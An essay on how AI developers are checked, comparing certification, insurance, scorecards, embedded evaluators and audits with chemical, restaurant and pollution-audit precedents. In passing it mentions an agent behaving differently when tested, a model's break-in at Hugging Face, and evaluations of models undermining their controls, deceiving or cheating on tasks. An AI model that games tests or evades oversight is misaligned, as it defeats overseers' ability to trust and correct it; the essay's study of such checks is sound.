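A company can meet ISO/IEC 42001 by having a sensible process and following it. The process may well make its AI safer, but PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* notes that the certificate doesn't show whether an agent behaves safely when someone tries to manipulate it. The company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement with a poor record in other industries.

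AIUC-1 is closer to a test of safety performance. According to Schellman, the first audit firm authorised to work on it, the test scenarios come from real incidents and cover areas such as security, reliability and privacy. The scenarios are therefore relevant to what business customers are likely to encounter, but they provide little evidence about disasters with no precedent. An agent might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

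Buyers can read too much into a certificate. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for accounting firms, announced that its certificate "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. The certificate covers Fieldguide's agents, not every product that uses the same underlying model. Frontier developers would benefit only indirectly, if companies chose their models to make passing easier.

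AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for AI agents. Selling certificates gives it a reason to be lenient, but it also has a reason to be strict, because it has to pay when an agent it has insured causes damage. This second incentive is an advantage over an ordinary certificate, though only for losses that the policy covers, since an insurer has no financial reason to test for other harms.

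### How a premium could reward safety

An insurer that set premiums by risk could make businesses pay more for being less safe, which a certificate can't do. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. The insurer expects to pay out $200,000 a year, and charges that plus its own costs. If better safeguards reduced the chance to 1%, the premium would fall by about $100,000. Even a company that cared only about money would buy those safeguards if they cost $60,000.

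AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist made this argument to Fortune (2025), comparing a passed audit to the airbags that earn a driver cheaper car insurance. American car insurers also set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Cristian Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Those efforts include charging risky clients more, inspecting them, making them pay part of each loss and refusing to insure them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects insurance to help least with small risks and accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because the market already punishes companies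 for those, and to help more with catastrophes that hit outsiders, which the market punishes least.

The price of AI insurance can depend on how well the system performs. Under Munich Re's aiSure policy, the insurer and client agree on an acceptable error rate for a particular AI system, and the policy pays out if the system does worse. Munich Re has to estimate how well the system really works to set the premium, so a good safety report wouldn't help a client whose system kept making mistakes.

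### What insurers cover now

Unlike aiSure, most insurance that covers AI wasn't written specifically for it. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others, which Allen cites, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in ordinary policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. Companies pay the same for that cover however careful they are with AI, so it doesn't reward safety.

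Insurers are starting to remove cover for harm involving generative AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers and has no connection with the ISO standards, introduced three optional exclusions for January 2026. One removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, when the injury arises "out of 'generative artificial intelligence'". The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines this as a trained system able to create content or responses, including text, images and code. If a hotel's chatbot falsely accused a guest of theft, a policy with this exclusion would not pay. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that the other two forms exclude bodily injury and property damage, and that one of them also excludes libel and similar injuries.

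The exclusion makes no exception for a hotel that tested its chatbot thoroughly. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted an even broader one that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under such wording, a company can't regain cover by choosing a safer developer.

An exclusion could still make some companies more careful, since they would have to bear their own losses. A large hotel chain would have good reason to test its chatbot if a lawsuit could cost it $10 million. A small hotel with $200,000 could lose only that much in the same lawsuit. The exclusion would do less to make the small hotel careful and would leave its victims without full compensation.

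It isn't clear how common the exclusions will become. According to Allen, more than 60 insurers had applied to use them in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. But AIG, one of the applicants, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, and the executive who helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think the worry is exaggerated. Insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and the two scholars expect specialist cover to develop as it did for cyberattacks.

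Specialist AI cover exists, but the amounts are small. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per client and AIUC up to $50 million. Demand seems strong. In a 2025 survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI. As with Fair Trade coffee, some of them may not pay the extra when they actually buy. They also wanted protection from the cost of accidents, which isn't the same as wanting safer AI.

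Cyber insurance offers a warning for AI insurance. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study Allen discusses, concluded that cyber insurers had competed more on price and generous cover than on their clients' security. Their requirements were shallow, and they often reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks. Allen replies that cyber insurers lacked reliable data and a way to see inside their clients' systems, and that better standards and a shared database of incidents could give AI insurers both. AI insurers currently have neither, and in a survey of the Lloyd's of London market, insurers mostly gave opinions because they had so little data on how clients used AI.

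### When the loss is too large to insure

Insurers can handle thousands of separate accidents more easily than one accident that hits thousands of clients. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and will rarely have more than 130. If all 10,000 use the same model and a single flaw causes every loss, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Products in thousands of companies now rely on a handful of frontier models, so AI losses could follow the second pattern.

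This is one reason frontier developers can buy so little cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks in 2025, although Semafor notes that accounts differed. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost $1.5 billion, and its insurance didn't pay for all of it.

A low coverage limit also weakens the premium as an incentive. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer that will pay no more than $300 million should charge only $300,000 a year for that risk, even if it knows the odds perfectly. Halving the chance of disaster would save the world an expected $500 million a year but save the developer only $150,000 in premiums. Protecting the value of its own business would give the developer a stronger reason to avoid the disaster, and insurance would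 add almost nothing to that incentive.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies that a business sets up and owns to cover itself. A captive can put money aside for a lawsuit, but it provides no independent check, because the developer would set its own premium.

Trout proposes a law that would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes and bar them from relying entirely on captive insurers. Ideally, a few major developers would jointly own a specialised insurer. Each would then lose money if another caused a disaster, so they would have a reason to insist on inspections, and they would also have the expertise to carry them out. Trout has a professional interest in AI insurance, but he thinks the market is unlikely to produce such an insurer unless the law requires it.

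## Which checks changed behaviour: chemical makers, restaurants, polluting factories and green claims

Trout's proposed insurer would give AI developers a financial reason to police one another. The American chemical industry set out to police itself in 1989 through Responsible Care, a safety programme with no such incentive and no checks from outside the industry. Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants, factory audits in India and a European proposal to punish false green claims each had something that Responsible Care lacked.

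### A pledge without an outside check

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own name. Other German carmakers later suffered in a similar way for Volkswagen's fraud. The chemical companies needed to improve together, but *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the work to the others.

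The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow ten principles and more than 100 management practices. These described activities but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the results, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short.

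The programme could still have worked, because the leading companies could embarrass the laggards at the association's meetings or teach them cheaper ways to cut waste. But it could also have attracted companies with poor records that wanted to point to their membership after an accident and make less effort in the meantime.

King and Lenox tested these possibilities in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories have to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals to the government, which gave the researchers data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because some chemicals are more dangerous than others, King and Lenox gave more weight to those for which a smaller spill counts as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and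 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of business, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

When the programme began, companies that polluted more than others in the same business were more likely to be members. So were large and well-known companies, which had more reputation to lose. Over the next six years, members improved more slowly than non-members.

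That last result is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme brought no extra improvement than that it slowed members down.

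The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Members' emissions fell too, but no faster than they had before 1990, while the rest of the industry had sped up its improvement. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Anyone who looked only at members' emissions would have thought the pledge was working. The same mistake would be easy to make with an AI developer whose safety results improve after it signs a pledge, if nobody compares it with developers that didn't sign.

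Responsible Care later added outside checks. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal government report credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, called the mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". These accounts show that the industry came to accept outside checks, but none compares members' emissions before and after the change, so they don't show that the checks reduced pollution.

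King and Lenox contrast the early programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. One detailed study credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It had the backing of a regulator, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case shut a plant down. It also had fewer companies to watch, and regulation reduced competition among them. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete fiercely and usually have no such regulator backing their pledges.

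### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. County inspectors already visited each restaurant about twice a year at random times, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

A restaurant starts an inspection with 100 points and loses some for each fault. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while anything lower appears as a number. A restaurant loses five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches, so one whose only fault was a few cockroaches could display an A.

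Jin and Leslie studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 for *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Before grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. Once restaurants had to display their cards, an A raised revenue by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. A B raised it by only 0.7%, and a C lowered it by about 1%. Inspections were randomly timed, so Jin and Leslie could fairly compare restaurants that had received a card with those still waiting for their first inspection under the new system.

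Hygiene scores also rose, by 4.4 points where the law required restaurants to display the card and by 3.25 where display was voluntary. This finding is somewhat weaker because the county had also changed its scoring rules twice. Jin and Leslie adjusted for those changes, but every restaurant inspected after January 1998 got a card, so they had no ungraded inspections from the same months for comparison.

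Restaurants' hygiene scores can rise because kitchens are cleaner or because inspectors are more lenient. An inspector might hesitate to deduct the point that would lose a restaurant its A. Jin and Leslie tried to rule out leniency by checking hospital records, and found that admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after the grades appeared.

The fall in hospital admissions made restaurant grades famous. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) count nearly 30 places around the world that have adopted grades since. In 61% of the policy debates they identified, someone cited the fall in illness as a reason to adopt them.

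### Why the health result doesn't hold up

Ho and his co-authors initially believed the result and wanted to build on it in a trial of restaurant grades they were planning in the Seattle area. To understand why hospital data seemed so much more informative in Los Angeles, they extended the records from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses.

The longer records showed a huge salmonella outbreak across Southern California in the years before the grades. Contaminated eggs from one large ranch appear to have been the main cause. Egg producers then introduced stricter testing and vaccination, and cases fell throughout the region. Jin and Leslie used data that began in 1995, after the peak, and compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which had largely escaped the outbreak. Some or all of the improvement they credited to the grades therefore came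 from the end of the outbreak.

Neighbouring Orange County had a similar outbreak but didn't grade restaurants.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles (grades from 1998) | Orange County (no grades) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the year Los Angeles introduced grades, cases there fell by about 20%. In Orange County they fell by about 41%.

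Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. No county there had, but the model showed an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles. They also found that the model relied on a false assumption that food-borne illnesses and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. After they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

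In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their conclusion. They find that illness in Los Angeles still fell relative to the rest of California, but concede that the fall isn't significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The outbreak happened in Southern California, so that is the better comparison, and Ho and colleagues have the stronger case. The health result might still be right if the grades also reduced illness in neighbouring counties, but Ho and colleagues looked for this and found no significant effect.

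The reanalysis estimates that mandatory grading had zero effect in the original years, but the margin of error is about 20% in either direction, so a health benefit can't be ruled out. Hospitals in Los Angeles admitted only about 213 people a year with salmonella, too few to detect the difference if grades had prevented one case in ten.

The revenue finding, that customers rewarded good grades and avoided bad ones, still stands because Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine it and it doesn't depend on hospital data. The rise in scores also stands, but it is harder to interpret without the hospital data, which were supposed to rule out lenient inspection as the cause. Ho had already raised doubts about grading in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project summarises his main findings as grade inflation in San Diego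 and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

Los Angeles was also an easy case for a market reward, because the diners who read the grade are the ones who might get food poisoning. A chemical plant's neighbours and the possible victims of a dangerous AI model often aren't customers of the company that puts them at risk.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, government inspections had failed to control industrial pollution. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered yearly outside audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to both the factory and the state regulator.

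The court had anticipated some of the problems with this. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could keep a client for only three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract more clients. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

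In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at whatever price it could get | A central pool, at 45,000 rupees per audit |
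| Who repeated the measurements | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings and without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings matched the repeats |

The researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some factories that were still under the old rules, without telling the auditors. This let them compare what auditors reported with the actual pollution in both groups.

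Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in smoke. They put 73% just below the limit, where a reading would comply but still be believable. The colleges found that only 19% were just below the limit and 59% were over it.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Only about 44% of readings at factories under the old rules were actually too high, so auditors hid about two in three violations. Under the new rules, they hid about one in seven. In the earlier model of real and apparent safety, this would raise p, the chance of catching a pretender, from about a third to more than four fifths.

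Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories that hadn't hired them. The new rules therefore changed how auditors behaved, by removing their financial reason to please the factory, and didn't simply select more honest ones.

### Cleaner factories, up to a point

The factories responded to the honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories under the new rules was lower by 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a factory could improve substantially and still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

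Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The estimate was also influenced by a few extreme readings under the old rules, and it fell by nearly half when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. They argue that the extreme readings were probably genuine, since those factories had long records of violations.

The regulator's penalties explain why the dirtiest factories changed most. It could order a factory to close or cut off its electricity, and about 10% of the factories had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the experiment. It used its harshest measures in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore much more likely to lead to a harsh penalty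 for a very dirty factory than for a slightly dirty one.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors began reporting noticeably higher pollution when pay for accuracy started in the second year, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change separately. The rules probably also depended on one another. Higher fees alone might have gone back to the factories as kickbacks. Repeat measurements without random assignment would still have let lenient auditors win more clients. Random assignment at the old fees would have left auditors too little money to do the work.

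Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300. It ran for only two years, and with more time factories or auditors might have corrupted the people repeating the measurements.

In every other audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hires the auditor. They suggest that auditors in complex industries may need to stay with a client for more than a year, because learning the business is expensive. This probably applies to AI developers, whose systems take far longer to understand than a boiler chimney.

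### Laws against false green claims

Gujarat's regulator punished factories for polluting, but a government can also punish companies for misleading people about how much they pollute. In March 2023, the European Commission proposed a Green Claims Directive covering statements to consumers such as "carbon neutral" or "eco-friendly packaging". Companies would have needed evidence and third-party verification for such claims, and would have faced penalties for breaking the rules. In the earlier model, the law would have increased both p and the penalty F.

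Dutordoir, Struyfs and van Brenk (2026), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Legitimacy*, measured unusual movements in the share prices of 1,524 EU-listed companies around six dates when news made the law more likely. On average, they found no significant reaction from investors.

Companies with a record of greenwashing had better share price reactions than others. This is surprising, since a law that makes greenwashing harder ought to hurt them. Dutordoir and her co-authors argue that the law would have helped these companies regain trust, because customers who no longer believed their claims might believe verified ones. Companies that depend on government contracts also did better, which fits this explanation, as trust is especially valuable to them. But share prices alone can't show whether this explanation is right, or whether investors had simply expected a tougher law or doubted that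 anyone would enforce this one.

In June 2025, before the directive had become law, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw it because of the administrative burden. Share prices again showed no significant reaction on average, and the companies with government contracts kept their earlier gains. Dutordoir and colleagues conclude that the improvement in companies' reputations outlasted the proposal. But nobody had yet verified any claims under the directive, so it is hard to see how customers could have come to trust them. A simpler explanation is that most investors never expected the law to make much difference. Shares in heavily indebted companies did react better than others to the announcement, so investors may have expected the rules to burden companies with little money to spare.

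The study is about company value and can't show whether companies made fewer false claims or polluted less, because the rules never applied to them. The EU's fund labels did take effect and barely changed what funds held, but they relied mostly on disclosure. Volkswagen was punished only after years of fraud, so its case is weak evidence of how companies behave when they expect to get caught. Penalties for false claims plausibly improve conduct, and the evidence from Gujarat supports this indirectly, but there is little direct evidence from anti-greenwashing laws.

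### Independence, outcomes, readable results and a penalty

According to King's Tuck article, the more successful self-regulation programmes often use third parties to check compliance. Gujarat had third-party auditors all along, but they concealed most violations. Their independence depended on who chose and paid them and whether anyone repeated their work. An AI developer that hires an outside assessor has met the standard of third-party checking, but not that of independence.

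It also mattered whether the check measured the harm itself. Responsible Care's codes listed management practices, and Los Angeles inspectors counted faults in kitchens. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution, so Duflo and colleagues could find out whether the reform had reduced it. A reduction is much harder to detect when the harm is rare, and even salmonella in Los Angeles was too uncommon to show whether the grades worked. Checks on catastrophic AI risk have to rely on warning signs such as failed safeguards, so it is more important that those signs predict the harm.

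Results need to be clear to the people who can act on them, but not necessarily to the public. Los Angeles diners ignored hygiene inspections until restaurants displayed the results as a letter grade in the window. In San Francisco, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*, showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A plain warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants with a warning became less likely to receive another. Few shoppers could have interpreted the chemical measurements in the Gujarat reports, but the regulator could understand them and punish the worst polluters.

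Either customers or the state can impose the penalty, but it has to reach the companies whose behaviour needs to change. A Los Angeles restaurant that dropped from an A to a B lost about 5% of its revenue, so even a small lapse could be expensive. Gujarat's regulator seldom gave slightly dirty factories as strong a reason to improve.

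## Checks on AI developers: scorecards, outside testing, audits and law

Frontier AI developers now face scorecards, outside testers, government reviews and new laws, but few of these checks are independent, measure outcomes, produce readable results and also carry a penalty.

### Two scorecards

Seven experts graded nine AI companies for the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using American school grades from A to F. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts, who were volunteers, decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. Each company's overall grade is the equally weighted average of its grades in six areas.

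| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

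The three leaders did best at sharing information and worst at preparing for extreme risks. Information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall grade, and another sixth depends on companies' published safety frameworks. The other areas also rely heavily on company documents. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

The four companies stay in the same order without the information and framework grades, so Anthropic's lead doesn't come only from publishing more. Current harms is the area closest to safety performance, and four of its nine indicators are sets of benchmark results. But Ren and colleagues' work suggests that a company may be able to raise even this grade by building a more capable model.

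Eight of the companies had also received grades the previous winter. Four grades have since fallen, three have stayed the same and only Meta's has risen. The panel has gained a member and the index has gained two indicators, so small changes in grades may be weak evidence of changes in the companies' conduct.

The institute hopes that comparing companies publicly will create reputational pressure. That pressure seems to have affected disclosure more than safety. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the survey for the winter edition, which was a first. But xAI, which had answered before, ignored the summer survey. While the institute was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally.

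Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades only disclosure, so a company can score well by fully describing a risky practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

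The index seemed to work at first. The eight companies in both of its first two editions raised their scores by an average of 19 points, although OpenAI gained only one. The average score then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because of new indicators and new companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on industry-wide incentives. If buyers consistently rewarded openness, more companies would presumably have chosen it.

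Business customers may be an exception. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, and earned about five times as many points for openness about how they build their models. Only four companies were in this group, but the result fits the idea that businesses are more demanding buyers.

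### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have often had access to a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside a company long before its release. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors its agents properly, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

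An "embedded" evaluator works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that these evaluators examine, at a minimum, how the developer monitors its own AI agents, what security limits it puts on them, and whether its models pursue their intended aims. It also recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

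In September 2026, several chief executives endorsed the idea of embedding evaluators. More than 100 researchers and others then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make it credible. The signatories say that evaluators should control what they publish, that no developer should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and that their pay should not depend on what they find. They also ask developers to use several evaluators and let them disclose their disagreements.

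Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access, and METR will publish the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some details would help attackers and others are commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see those details and give the public their conclusions. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that secrecy makes outside checks impossible, but the public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

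That trust depends partly on who chooses the evaluator. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest under a system that stopped factories from choosing and paying them. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's include the consulting firm Accenture, which formed a joint business group with Anthropic in 2025 to sell AI services. This commercial tie is hard to reconcile with the open letter's conditions, even if Accenture does careful work.

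### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the company's staff. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

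OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

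The three give different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was over the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Their joint letter adds that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

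Outsiders can't settle this without seeing OpenAI's evidence. A developer must be able to fire people who mishandle its secrets, and more of those secrets will be at risk once evaluators work inside the company. But METR relied on a contact whom the company it was investigating could fire. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may also tell evaluators less.

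Whistleblowing policies can't fully solve this. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's policy reasonable on paper but said Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. Employees can also resign in protest, as one Anthropic researcher did in September. Resigning is a fairly strong signal of worry because it usually costs them pay, but the public may not learn what they saw.

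### OpenAI's narrower version of the promise

The dismissed employees feared that OpenAI would use their case to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors. But OpenAI kept METR and, on November 16, named it in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of two of these assessments show how limited the first phase is.

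| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four months | Six weeks |
| Question | Do models try to undermine the controls on them, and would anyone detect it? | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? |
| Arrangement | Six people, with rules limiting what they can see | Staff working at OpenAI's offices |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe useful work that outsiders could not otherwise do. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but thought the programme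 fell short of Altman's pledge.

Altman had made that pledge in response to Anthropic's, so this was a small race to the top. Anthropic announced a more demanding check, and Altman matched the announcement within days. But the practice that followed two months later was weaker than his pledge, and customers had no easy way at the time to compare the two companies' access rules.

Apollo had negotiated the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and soon used that right. On December 4, less than three weeks after the pilot's announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo might now be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it. A conventional audit might have ended with only a vague report.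 If OpenAI widens the access, that will be good evidence that the right to speak publicly has some effect.

### Government tests that delayed releases

Governments run their own testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US government has also shown that it can keep a model off the market. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Anthropic could offer it again from July 1. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, to allow time for assessments. It released the model publicly on July 9.

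These interventions changed conduct more directly than any scorecard, since two developers restricted products they wanted to sell. The government was mainly concerned with national security, and in Anthropic's case with hacking ability, so its tests may not cover every serious danger. Officials also decided not to publish their framework for evaluating frontier models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Publishing some details could help attackers, but secrecy prevents customers from learning what a model had to do to pass. Developers also can't easily show that officials treated them unfairly, which matters because another part of the same government has punished Anthropic over a contract dispute.

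The White House has asked for private audits too. In September, six companies signed an accord that included independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed that by December 31 each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

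The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A developer could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

### How to pay an auditor

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on races to the bottom with Askell and Hadfield, led a more demanding proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*. It calls for audits of the whole organisation, not only its models, and sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. A buyer who knew the level, and not just that the company had been audited, could tell a brief visit from a thorough investigation. A six-week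 project with restricted access would be near the bottom of this scale.

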